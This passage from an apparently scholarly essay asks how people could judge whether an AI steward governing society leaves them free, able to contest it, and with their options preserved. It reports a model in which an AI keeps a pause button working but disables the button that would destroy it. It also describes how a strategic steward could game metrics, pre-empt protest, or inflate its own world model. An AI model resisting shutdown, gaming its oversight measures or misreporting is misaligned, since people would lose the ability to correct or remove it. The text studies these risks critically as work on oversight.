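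Many liberals reject this definition of freedom and hold what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called the negative view of liberty, that people are free as long as nobody prevents them from doing what they want. On this view, a government takes away people's freedom when it arrests them, closes their newspaper or refuses them a passport, but a steward that never does such things takes no freedom from anyone, however powerful it is. Thomas Simpson has also argued that the republican standard is impossible to meet, because a large enough group of citizens could always band together and dominate the rest.

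Other defenders of negative liberty, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think the master's power reduces people's freedom to the extent that it makes future interference more likely.

Hong Kong illustrates the disagreement. It came first in the Human Freedom Index in 2015 and 2016, although its residents could not elect their chief executive and the government in Beijing had the final say over its constitution. Its ranking fell steeply after Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. A liberal can say that people in Hong Kong were free in 2015 and later lost much of that freedom, as the index recorded. A republican would reply that they had depended on Beijing's restraint all along, and that the top ranking hid this.

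Sparrow suspects that the negative view appeals to researchers working on friendly AI partly because it suits the wealthy people and companies that fund them. That may be true, but it doesn't make the view wrong. A better argument against it is that domination affects people even when nobody interferes with them. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people would try to please a powerful AI in case it turned against them. V-Dem's existing question about self-censorship in the media might reveal some of this caution, though cautious people may also hide their opinions from researchers.

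The liberal reply is strongest if the steward will go on leaving people alone. But a good record can't show this by itself, because a strategic steward would probably have a good record too. Liberals therefore have their own reason to ask whether people could still overrule or remove the steward. They can value that power because it makes future interference less likely, while Pettit considers it part of being free.

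## How could tolerated dissent and the power to contest be measured?

The clearest evidence that people can challenge an AI steward is that some of them do, but an absence of protest is hard to interpret. If a country under an AI steward goes a year without a large protest, people may have little to complain about, they may be afraid, or they may have decided that protest achieves nothing. Only the first explanation reflects well on the steward, and counting protests doesn't show which one is true.

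### Why a quiet country is hard to interpret

The economist Timur Kuran calls hiding what one really wants because of pressure from others "preference falsification". *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore seem unshakeable and then collapse after a trivial event makes the opposition look slightly bigger.

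For example, in a group of ten people, one will protest alone, two will join once they see two others protesting, and the other seven are waiting to see 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 protesters. The protest stays at one person. Then an official insults one of the two people who were waiting for two protesters, and that person is now willing to join after seeing only one. That makes two protesters, which is enough for the next person to join, and the crowd grows to nine even though only one person's feelings have changed. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part in them. By hiding their dislike of the old governments, they had misled one another about the chances of an uprising.

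A steward that reads private messages might know how close a country is to such a moment when its citizens do not.

Records of repression are just as hard to interpret. Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, point out that governments and dissidents each act on what they expect the other to do. Governments impose curfews, watch organisers and arrest leaders before anyone marches, and people who expect a beating stay at home. In both cases, the protest that would have revealed the repression never happens. This creates selection bias, because the protests that do happen are not a fair sample of the ones people wanted to hold.

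Suppose 100 groups want to protest under each of two stewards. The first steward leaves organisers alone, 90 groups march, and the police break up nine of the marches, or 10 percent. The second quietly stops 98 groups in advance and breaks up neither of the two remaining marches, so it looks more tolerant.

Ritter and Conrad add that groups that march despite preventive repression are unusually determined. The government can't tell whether more force would work, and may make concessions instead. Ritter and Conrad therefore expected protest to provoke repression mainly where governments do not repress in advance. To test this, they needed protests to vary for reasons unrelated to the government's plans, so they used rain, which should keep marchers at home without changing the government's orders. They compared daily rainfall with records of dissent and repression in African provinces from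 1990 to 2012 and in American states from 1974 to 1995.

Ritter and Monroe (who previously published as Conrad) corrected two data errors in the study in 2024. In the corrected results, each extra act of dissent raised the measure of repression by 0.27 in African democracies but by only 0.002 in non-democracies, where preventive repression is more likely. The rainfall results fit the theory less well. After accounting for annual rainfall, wet days were associated with slightly less dissent in the non-democracies but slightly more in the African democracies and the American states. This casts some doubt on the estimates, but the argument about missing protests doesn't depend on rain.

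If a capable steward could foresee unrest, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, it might prevent it without leaving the usual signs, such as curfews or arrests. It could delay a few messages, or offer the most likely organiser a good job in another city.

### Asking people indirectly

If people's behaviour doesn't reveal what they want, researchers can ask them, but someone who hides an opinion in public may also hide it from an interviewer. A list experiment lets people answer honestly without admitting to anything. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin’s popularity real?*, used the method in Russia in early 2015, with about 1,600 people in each survey. It works like this:

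1. The researchers divide the respondents into two groups at random.
2. One group sees a list of three politicians. The other sees the same three plus Vladimir Putin.
3. Each person says how many of the politicians they support, but not which ones.
4. The researchers subtract the first group's average from the second's.

In January 2015 the averages were 1.11 and 1.92. Because the lists were assigned at random, the difference of 0.81 should come from including Putin's name, which implies that 81 percent supported him. When interviewers asked directly, 86 percent said they did. The list estimate had a margin of error of about ten points, so there was little evidence that people were lying.

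Someone who answers "two" reveals nothing about Putin. Only people who support everyone on the longer list, or no one, give themselves away.

The same researchers repeated the exercise after Russia had become more repressive, and Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, report much larger gaps. In surveys from November 2020 to June 2021, between 63 and 69 percent of people said directly that they supported Putin, but the lists implied between 40 and 54 percent. On its own, this would suggest that many Russians were now afraid to be honest. But the researchers had also made lists with figures whom Russians have no obvious reason to lie about:

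| Person | Direct question | List estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% and 44% (two lists) |
| Fidel Castro, late Cuban leader, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Leonid Brezhnev, late Soviet leader, June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Pavel Grudinin, Communist presidential candidate, June 2021 | 30% | 18% |
| Alexei Navalny, jailed opposition leader, March 2021 | 22% | 23% |

Castro's 22-point gap is more likely to come from artificial deflation, in which people count too few items when a list gets longer, than from a fifth of Russians pretending to admire him. Deflation of that size could also account for nearly all of Putin's gap. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but they can't be sure, because deflation may differ from one politician to another. If it also lowered the estimate for Navalny, he had more support than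 people admitted.

The political scientists Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found larger gaps in China. They ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people selected to match the census by age, gender, income and province. In June, 94 percent said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, while the lists put support at 65 to 70 percent. Support for China's system of government was 86 percent when people were asked directly and just over 50 percent using the lists. The researchers regard even the list estimates as upper bounds, since people may have feared that someone was watching them online.

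Deflation as large as Castro's would explain most of these gaps, but not what the same surveys found about fear. Asked directly, only 8 percent of those unwilling to protest said they were afraid of the consequences. The lists gave an estimate that nearly 40 percent of respondents were staying away from protests out of fear, and deflation would have made that estimate too low. Careless answers could have raised it, because random answers pull every estimate towards 50 percent. But about three-quarters of respondents would have had to answer at random to turn 8 percent into 40.

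Asking people under a steward about fear would also be more useful than asking about approval. People may approve of a steward because it runs good hospitals, even if they could not oppose it. Approval figures can also change the opinions they are meant to measure. In survey experiments in Russia, *Endogenous Popularity* found that telling people about Putin's popularity changed their actual support for him, not just what they were willing to say.

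List experiments with samples of this size can't detect a change of a few percentage points. Interviewers have also noticed respondents counting items on their fingers, which a steward with cameras could see. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) uses a cruder method, comparing how often people refuse to answer questions about their rulers with how often they refuse harmless political ones. If 15 percent skip the first kind and 10 percent the second, about 5 percent may be keeping quiet out of caution. This method misses anyone who lies instead of refusing. All of these methods depend on people believing that the steward can't find out what they answered.

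### Dissent that is allowed and dissent that works

Dissent can be permitted and still have no effect. Surveys might show that hardly anyone is afraid, while people march every weekend and newspapers attack the steward daily, without any of it changing what the steward does.

Tolerating dissent is usually risky for a human ruler, so it is evidence of the ruler's confidence or principles. The risk falls as a ruler becomes harder to remove. A steward that no protest could threaten can tolerate every protest without risk. We would therefore expect complete tolerance both from a steward that respects its critics and from one that has no reason to care about them.

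Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe human agency as people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People could keep formal authority over an AI while losing this ability. Sienicki and Sienicki represent agency as a number from 0 to 1, but they say the scale is not calibrated and leave open how to count influence that some people have and others lack.

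Tswana chiefs in Botswana had to hold regular public meetings, called *kgotla*, at which people could speak on local policy. According to *Botswana’s Misunderstood “Miracle”* (Anim, 2025), a chief who lost people's trust could lose their obedience or even the position itself. The right to speak mattered because the chief needed people to cooperate, but an AI steward with machines to carry out its orders would not need their cooperation.

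### A ruler who has never lost

The most important decision people could contest is who rules. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defines democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. *Classifying Political Regimes* (Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues, 1996), which Przeworski co-wrote, applied this definition literally to 141 countries. To count as a democracy, a country needed an elected chief executive, an elected legislature and more than one party. Under what researchers now call the alternation rule, a country where the same rulers keep winning doesn't count as a democracy until they have lost an election and left office.

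The rule exists because a government that wins every election because people like it, and would leave if it lost, can look identical to one that holds elections only because it knows it will win. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010), in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, call the two "observationally equivalent". In Malaysia, the ruling coalition won the first two elections after independence but fell short of a majority of votes in 1969, then suspended parliament and rewrote the rules. In Japan, the Liberal Democratic Party governed from 1955 until it lost in 1993 and left office. Before those elections, nobody could be certain which kind of government each country had.

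In Botswana, the hardest case, the Botswana Democratic Party had won every election since independence in 1966, with several parties competing, little visible repression and no apparent fraud. Alvarez and colleagues still classified the country as a dictatorship, because they would rather misclassify a democracy as a dictatorship than the reverse. Cheibub and colleagues gave it the same classification but flagged it as a possible mistake.

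The party lost in 2024, and President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded at once and helped with the transition. The rule now treats Botswana as it treats Japan, and counts the earlier years under the same electoral rules as democratic. Anim thinks the test was always unfair. In 1974, when the party had 85 percent of the vote, its leader Seretse Khama refused widespread demands to merge all parties into one, and Anim argues that such choices had made democracy a habit long before the party lost. The Australian political scientist Kenneth Good, whom Botswana expelled in 2005 after he criticised its leaders, had called the system authoritarian. Both had evidence for their views, but it was not clear how the party would respond to defeat until it lost.

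Knutsen and Wig (2015) object that voters seldom remove a government that delivers strong economic growth, so the alternation rule tends to misclassify young democracies that are doing well. This objection matters even more for an AI steward, which might govern so well that it won every vote on its future for a century. People would then have excellent figures on health and income but no evidence that it would leave if asked, and they would become less likely to ask as the figures improved.

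A steward that has promised to yield but has never had to is therefore in Botswana's position before 2024, but it is harder to judge for two reasons. Cheibub and colleagues use a ruler's departure to judge the years before it, when the ruler was presumably much the same, whereas people under a steward would want to judge the years ahead. A steward that gave way in year 10 might also have far more power by year 40.

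The other difficulty is that a steward may have no prospect of returning to power after giving it up. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) presents Przeworski's argument that rulers give up office when they believe their opponents would do the same, which is easiest to believe if it has happened before. As of 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had a peaceful transfer of power between parties through an election. Unlike a defeated party, which can hope to return at the next election, a strategic steward that expected people to switch it off for good would lose everything by keeping its promise.

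### Measures of human influence

Since people can't dismiss a steward every year just to see what happens, they would need some evidence of influence between one dismissal and the next. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for three areas:

- **Economy:** AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make; how much AI systems spend without supervision; and how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.
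- **Culture:** the share of widely consumed material that people mainly created, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are, and how well AI systems can move people emotionally, persuade them or invent new ideologies.
- **Politics:** how complex laws are, as a proxy for whether people can understand them; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security; and how far democratic procedures really affect outcomes.

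These indicators would be most useful for detecting a gradual loss of influence that nobody chose. After a deliberate handover, most of them would only confirm that it had happened. For example, if people have put an AI in charge of policy, the role of AI in policymaking will be large whether or not they can overrule it.

A steward could also improve some of the figures without giving people any influence. For example, a one-line law that lets the steward do whatever it thinks best would score well on how easy laws are to understand. The last political indicator, the effect of democratic procedures on outcomes, comes closest to measuring contestation, but Kulveit and colleagues don't say how to calculate it. They also leave open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and at what point a loss of influence becomes critical.

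### Six candidate measures of contestation

A more direct approach is to track what happens when someone challenges the steward. The table lists six possible measures. People have used some of them to judge human institutions, but nobody has tested any of them on an AI that governs.

| Measure | Existing use | How a steward could satisfy it emptily |
|---|---|---|
| Share of challenges that succeed | Courts and tribunals publish such figures | Give way on parking fines and never on its own powers |
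| Time to reversal | Courts record how long cases take | Settle easy cases in days and leave hard ones pending |
| Whether reversals last | Follow-up is patchy | Repeal a rule and bring it back under another name |
| Cost to the challenger | Surveys ask about legal costs | Make appeals free, then quietly treat challengers worse |
| Access to independent information | Democracy indices rate press freedom | Allow thousands of news outlets that all rely on its data |
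| Scheduled exercises in which people overturn a random sample of decisions | Apparently untried | Exempt important decisions as emergencies |

The success rate is the easiest of these to calculate and perhaps the easiest to manipulate. Suppose people challenge 1,000 decisions in a year. The steward reverses 60 percent of the 990 that concern matters such as parking fines, and none of the ten that concern surveillance, the police and its own authority. The overall success rate is 59 percent. People would need a separate rate for the decisions that matter most, and someone other than the steward would have to decide in advance which those are.

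Even then, a low rate might mean that the steward usually decides well, and a high rate might mean that it makes many mistakes. The selection problem also applies here, since people who expect to lose, or to suffer for trying, don't appeal.

Average resolution times can mislead because they usually cover only finished cases. If a steward settles 50 challenges in 30 days each and leaves 50 others open for three years, the average is 30 days unless the open cases are counted too. A fast decision also does little for someone whose house the steward has already demolished. To check whether a reversal lasts, researchers should look again after one year and after five to see if the contested practice has returned, even under a different legal basis.

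Challenging a decision may harm people only later, through a slower permit or a lost promotion. Researchers could compare challengers with other people, but challengers are probably already unusual, like the determined protesters whom Ritter and Conrad describe. A fairer test would offer help with an appeal to 1,000 people chosen at random from 2,000 with similar grievances. If everyone offered help, including those who didn't appeal, later did worse as a group than the other 1,000 at work or in dealings with officials, the appeals would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to keep the list of participants secret from a strategic steward, because it could deliberately treat them well if it knew who they were.

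Access to information is of little use if nobody seeks it out. Researchers gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, but the students rarely looked for political news until the researchers encouraged them to. Counting independent outlets would not show whether people read them. It would be better to choose an embarrassing fact about the steward that an independent body has confirmed, and measure how many people have heard of it a month after it is published.

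Scheduled exercises are the most ambitious of the six. Each year, a lottery might pick 50 of the steward's decisions, and a panel of citizens, also chosen by lot, could overturn any of them. Random choice avoids the selection problem, because neither the steward nor its critics decide which cases come up. But the panel may never see the cases that matter. If the steward would resist losing 1 percent of its decisions, a sample of 50 has a 61 percent chance of including none of them, so the lottery would have to draw extra cases from areas such as policing.

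A defender of the steward could object that overturning a sound decision about vaccines as a test might kill people. The panel could leave such decisions alone, but if it never overturned anything, it would not learn whether the steward would obey. Limiting the test to decisions that can be overturned without harm makes it safe, but also makes it easy for a strategic steward to comply.

People could learn more by taking back a whole ministry for a month, starting on a randomly chosen date. This would also show whether anyone still knew how to run it. A steward that expected to get the ministry back would give up little by cooperating. To remove that expectation, people could vote at the end of the month on who should keep it.

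## How can preserved options be measured?

Taking back one ministry would test only one option. People under a steward would also want to know which other options they still have, such as emigrating, founding a new city or governing themselves again. Official statistics mostly record what people do, so if nobody crosses a border, the statistics look the same whether it is open or closed.

### What waiting is worth

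In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as clearing an ancient forest. They showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out one advantage of keeping the forest, which is the chance to learn more about it before deciding. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value.

Suppose a steward can clear a forest now or ten years from now. Farmland would be worth 60 in each decade, while the standing forest would be worth 30 in the first. There is a 40 percent chance that the forest's plants contain a valuable drug, which would make the forest worth 150 in the second decade. Otherwise it would be worth 10. People will know whether the drug exists by the time the second decade begins.

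| Choice | First decade | Second decade, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Keep for good | 30 | 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 10 = 66 | 96 |
| Wait, then choose | 30 | 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 60 = 96 | 126 |

Waiting is better than either clearing the forest now or keeping it for good, but an analyst who compares only those two would clear it. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as what learning is worth if people keep the forest for now, which here is 126 − 96, or 30. OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the same term for the gain from waiting over the better of the other two choices, which is only 126 − 120, or 6. OECD's figure is negative if clearing at once is worth more than waiting, but Traeger's never is, because people can ignore what they learn. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*,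 adds that the result does not depend on people disliking risk.

A steward that waited would usually have the worse record. After ten years it would have produced 30, against 60 for a steward that cleared the forest at once. After twenty years it would still be behind, with 90 against 120, in the 60 percent of cases where the drug failed. Because the wrong choice would usually produce the better results, people would have to judge the decision by what the steward could have known at the time.

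Waiting helps only if people can learn something in the meantime. If the steward blocked research on the forest's plants, waiting would be worth 96, and clearing would be the right decision. Delay can also do permanent damage. As the OECD points out, a government that waits for better climate science before cutting emissions avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet keeps warming.

Estimates of how much quasi-option value matters in practice vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, however, the 158 respondents implicitly priced the loss of a year in which to learn more at over 75 percent of what they would pay for the clean-up.

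### Why counting options fails

Calculating quasi-option value requires a list of possible futures, with a value and a probability for each. Nobody could write such a list for a whole civilisation. Counting options looks easier because it doesn't require judging what each one is worth.

Economists call the options open to a person an opportunity set. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three rules for deciding which of two sets offers more freedom:

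1. All sets with only one option offer the same freedom, since none of them allows a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more.

Each rule sounds harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, by number of options. Rule 1 makes a train alone tie with a blue car alone. Rule 3 keeps the two sets tied when a red car is added to both. Repeating such steps makes all sets of the same size tie, and rule 2 puts larger sets above smaller ones.

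Most people would say that a train and a red car offer more choice than a red car and a blue car, so rule 3 is wrong when options resemble one another. Under this rule, twenty news channels that all support an AI steward would count as ten times as many options as two newspapers, only one of which supports it. Sen also objected that three dreadful options do not give a person as much freedom as three good ones. Counting also ignores why an option is unavailable. A road that the police have closed reduces the count by as much as a road that a landslide has blocked. Ryan (2012) notes in *Freedom* that economists who take the set of options as given ignore negative freedom.

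Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe (2002) avoid the problem of similar options by valuing features instead. Each feature has a weight, which counts once if at least one option in the set has that feature. Suppose that supporting the steward and opposing it each have a weight of 10, and that each outlet's distinguishing feature has a weight of 0.1. The twenty friendly channels then score 10 + 20 × 0.1 = 12, while the two rival newspapers score 10 + 10 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2.

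People often don't know what they will want later, so David Kreps (1979) valued a set of options by the best choice it would allow under each possible future taste, averaged over those tastes. Suppose a young woman has a 70 percent chance of preferring city life when she is older and a 30 percent chance of preferring a farm. The life she prefers would be worth 10 to her and the other 2. If only the city is open to her, her prospects are worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If both are open, they are worth 10, so the farm adds 2.4 even though she will probably never live there. A second city much like the first would add almost nothing. The forest calculation has the same form, but it depends on what people later learn about the forest rather than about their own tastes.

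Both answers rely on the judgements that counting was supposed to avoid. Somebody has to choose the weights or the probabilities, and on Kreps's measure the steward could also change people's tastes. If it persuaded everyone to prefer cities, it could close the farm without lowering its score. The option of dismissing the steward could lose its value in the same way. To prevent this, people would have to value options by what someone might conceivably want, rather than by what the steward predicts they will want.

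### Three measures from AI research

AI researchers have also needed to measure options without first settling what people value. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the resulting state of the world. Channel capacity is a term from communication theory, and here it means the most information, in bits, that the agent's choice of action could carry about that state. Someone with four buttons that open four different doors has 2 bits of empowerment, because 2 bits can distinguish four possibilities. If all four buttons open the same door, or open doors at random, the person has zero bits.

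Empowerment is a property of the agent that is acting. Klyubin and colleagues had in mind an animal or robot in its own surroundings, but later researchers proposed that an AI should try to increase the empowerment of the human it assists.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) wanted to discourage AI systems from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. Their measure, relative reachability, gives every state of the world a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the sooner the AI could bring that state about. It compares these numbers with a baseline, such as the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing, and averages the losses over all states, without letting gains in some states cancel losses in others. If an AI steward builds a dam that floods a valley and puts 200 of 1,000 equally reachable states beyond reach, the steward has lost a fifth of what it could have brought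 about.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, measures options in terms of goals instead of states. The researchers give the AI a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them compared with doing nothing. If an action raises its prospects for one goal from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers them for another from 0.6 to 0.4, the changes add up to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Penalising gains discourages the AI from collecting power it doesn't need for its task.

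The last two measures are defined from the AI's point of view, so they are poor guides to what people under a steward have lost. Suppose the steward locks the gates of a city and keeps the key. The residents can no longer leave, so their empowerment falls. But relative reachability barely changes, because the steward can still open the gates and reach every state it could reach before.

Empowerment is also a flawed measure, because it counts any difference between outcomes as valuable, however trivial, and assumes that people use their options perfectly.

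### Human power in bits

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to combine the strengths of these measures. They define power as the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals, measure it from the human's side, and add it up across people in a way that favours the weakest. They intend this as an objective for an AI to pursue, but an outsider could in principle use the same formulas to judge an AI.

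The calculation starts with a single person and a single goal, which is any condition the person might want the world to meet. The person's capability for that goal, C, is 1 if the condition already holds. Otherwise, it is the average capability one step later, multiplied by a number slightly below 1 so that distant success counts for less. In effect, C is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they tried, reduced for delay. It accounts for human error, other people's likely actions and the AI's behavior. The AI does not need information about what anyone actually wants, because the calculation covers every goal on the list.

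A person's power, I, combines all of these capabilities:

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all goals).

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. If someone can attain any of eight goals for certain, the sum is 8 and the person has 3 bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the sum is 8 × 0.25 = 2, and the person has 1 bit. With an exponent of 1 the person would have 2 bits, so the higher exponent gives more weight to reliability. An exponent of 2 also makes the measure symmetric between full control and no control. If one of eight outcomes occurs at random whatever the person does, the sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, which gives −3 bits, compared with 3 bits for full control.

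Because C allows for mistakes, longer menus don't always increase it. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is twenty times as likely to pick the item they want as any other item. With 19 items, they pick the right one about 53 percent of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. With 100 items, they succeed 17 percent of the time and have 1.5 bits. Empowerment, which ignores such mistakes, would rise from 4.2 to 6.6 bits.

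To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people),

where ξ (xi) sets how much inequality matters and can be any number above 0. Take ξ = 1. Two people with 3 bits each give a sum of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so P is 2. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, the total number of bits is the same, but the sum is 1/32 + 1/2 and P is only about 0.9.

Whether a steward may sacrifice a minority depends on ξ. In the earlier example, a steward persecuted 10,000 people out of 100 million and lowered the Human Development Index by 0.00002. If everyone started with 10 bits and the victims lost all of theirs, then with ξ = 1, P would fall by 0.14, and the steward could make up for it by giving everyone else about 11 percent more goals that they can attain for certain. With ξ = 2, P would fall by 6.7, and no gain to the others could make up for it. An earlier version of the theory,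 *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), required ξ to be at least 1 to protect a person's last bit of power. But ξ = 1 protects that bit only against being traded for gains to one other person. If three people have 1 bit each, raising two of them slightly above 2 bits outweighs taking the third person's only bit.

A final formula combines P over time and across possible futures. It discounts later power somewhat and gives extra weight to bad periods and bad outcomes, so a steward could not easily justify a generation of helplessness by promising more power afterwards.

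P also depends on the number of people. One person with 3 bits scores 3, while two people with 3 bits each score 2, because anyone with limited power adds to the sum that the formula penalises. Someone who dies would stay in the calculation with almost no power, so killing people would not improve the score, but preventing births would. Heitzig and Potham expect such population-ethics problems and do not resolve them.

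### A steward that keeps people from destroying it

In one of Heitzig and Potham's simple models, an AI that tries to increase human power decides whether people have a button that pauses it and a button that destroys it. Its help makes people more powerful, so they lose some power temporarily if they pause it and permanently if they destroy it. For most settings of the model, the AI keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button. In a simulation where its help raised a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, the AI kept the pause button only if it expected people to press it less than about one time in eleven.

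Heitzig and Potham are not sure that it is a fault for the AI to refuse destruction, since it does so only when refusing increases human power on the whole. For judging a steward, however, the fault is serious, because people are trying to find out whether they are better off with the steward, and the steward's own estimate of that decides whether they may get rid of it. The steward could score well on preserved options and still fail every test of contestation.

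Another awkward result of the theory is that an AI following it might spread false beliefs about how other people will behave, if those beliefs helped people to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham call for independent critics to attack the whole approach. Their 2025 version includes algorithms that use machine learning to approximate the theory's measure of power. They plan to develop others for models of the world that are too large for exact computation, but nobody can currently measure how many bits of power the average citizen of any country has.

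### Who supplies the model and the list of goals?

C is the probability that someone would achieve a goal if they tried, and most people never try most things, so C has to be estimated from a model of the world. For a whole society, the steward might be the only one able to build such a model. If the steward reported that people would succeed in each of eight goals 90 percent of the time, when the true figure was 50 percent, their power would appear to be 2.7 bits instead of 1. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn of "convenient" but inaccurate models, especially of human behavior.

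Researchers could check part of the model by experiment. Each year, volunteers chosen by lot could try to emigrate, start a critical newspaper or sue the steward, and researchers could compare their success rates with the model's predictions. The researchers would need to keep the volunteers' identities secret, for the same reason as in the trials of appeals. Some options, such as dissolving a government, can't be tested this way because people can't try them repeatedly just to measure how often they work.

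The list of goals is just as open to abuse. When a person can achieve every goal with certainty, their power depends only on the number of goals, so the formula has all the faults of counting. Suppose the list has eight goals and one of them is dismissing the steward. Removing that option reduces a person's power by 0.19 bits. If the steward lengthens the list to 1,024 goals by adding flavours of ice cream, removing it reduces their power by only 0.0014 bits.

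Heitzig and Potham see this danger and suggest treating every state in the model as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But whoever chooses how finely the model divides the world then decides what counts. A model that distinguishes a thousand desserts and only two forms of government has the same bias as the long list. Reporting a few options separately, including emigration and the dismissal of the steward, would be cruder, but it would make it much harder to hide the loss of an important option among many trivial ones.

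### Options that lapse when people lose a skill

People can lose an option even if no one deliberately takes it away. For example, a legal right to dismiss the steward is of little use if people no longer know how to run a power grid or a hospital without the steward.

The best-known evidence that working with AI erodes a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four centres in Poland introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it in some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied only the examinations done without AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 such examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the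 three months after. The confidence interval for the six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was not randomised, and the patients before and after differed: 62 percent were women before and 55 percent after. The researchers adjusted for several such differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remain, and notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, but that could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season or an existing trend might explain the drop in detection, and found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the finding.

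Mori then took part in a study that did not confirm this finding. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent with the AI and 27.2 percent afterwards, and the differences were not significant. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI and fell to 36.3 percent afterwards, but after adjusting for the mix of patients there was no lasting change in either direction. Some of these doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed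 a modest effect.

The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after the AI is gone. If so, people might be able to take back work from a steward, provided they had once learned to do it. Every doctor in both studies had learned to find growths without AI, but after fifty years under a steward, there might be nobody left who had.

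A measure of options would miss this loss if it included the steward's help. In Heitzig and Potham's formulas, an AI that does everything for people raises their capabilities, because they attain more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham propose making the AI assume that it may break down at any time, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it too much. People judging a steward could calculate power twice, with its help and without it. If a population could attain eight goals with the steward but only two without it, its power would be 3 bits in the first calculation and 1 bit in the second. A widening gap would show that the population was becoming more dependent on the steward, even while the first figure rose. To obtain the second figure, people would have to practice working unaided, for example by running hospitals and power stations without the steward for several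 weeks a year.

### Which options should a steward close?

A steward that kept every option open would leave people free to build a pandemic weapon. Hardly anyone wants that, so a loss of options should not always count against the steward.

Measures that cover everyone can partly address this problem. Someone who can already attain 1,024 goals gains 0.0014 bits from also being able to build the weapon, while each person it kills loses all their options. Heitzig and Potham therefore hypothesize, but don't prove, that their AI would be very reluctant to give people the means to harm others. Quasi-option value supports the same conclusion, because people can repeal a ban on making the weapon if it proves mistaken, but they can't undo the weapon's release.

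A steward could misuse this argument to ban anything it disliked. It could say that an independent newspaper might start a riot, or that switching the steward off would lead to deaths, and the second claim might be true. A steward that closed options for good reasons could publish what it had closed and why, keep each ban as narrow as the danger allowed, and let people overrule it. A ban on synthesizing a few viruses meets that standard far more easily than a ban on studying biology. Bans that make the steward harder to remove need the closest scrutiny, because a strategic steward would want them whether or not the danger was real.

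## Compared with what should a steward be given credit?

Every indicator so far, from life expectancy to bits of power, can show that a country improved under a steward. How much credit the steward deserves depends on the counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without the steward. If one country hands over power, people can compare it with its neighbours, but if the steward governs the whole world, there is no other country to use for comparison.

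### Credit for the technology and credit for the handover

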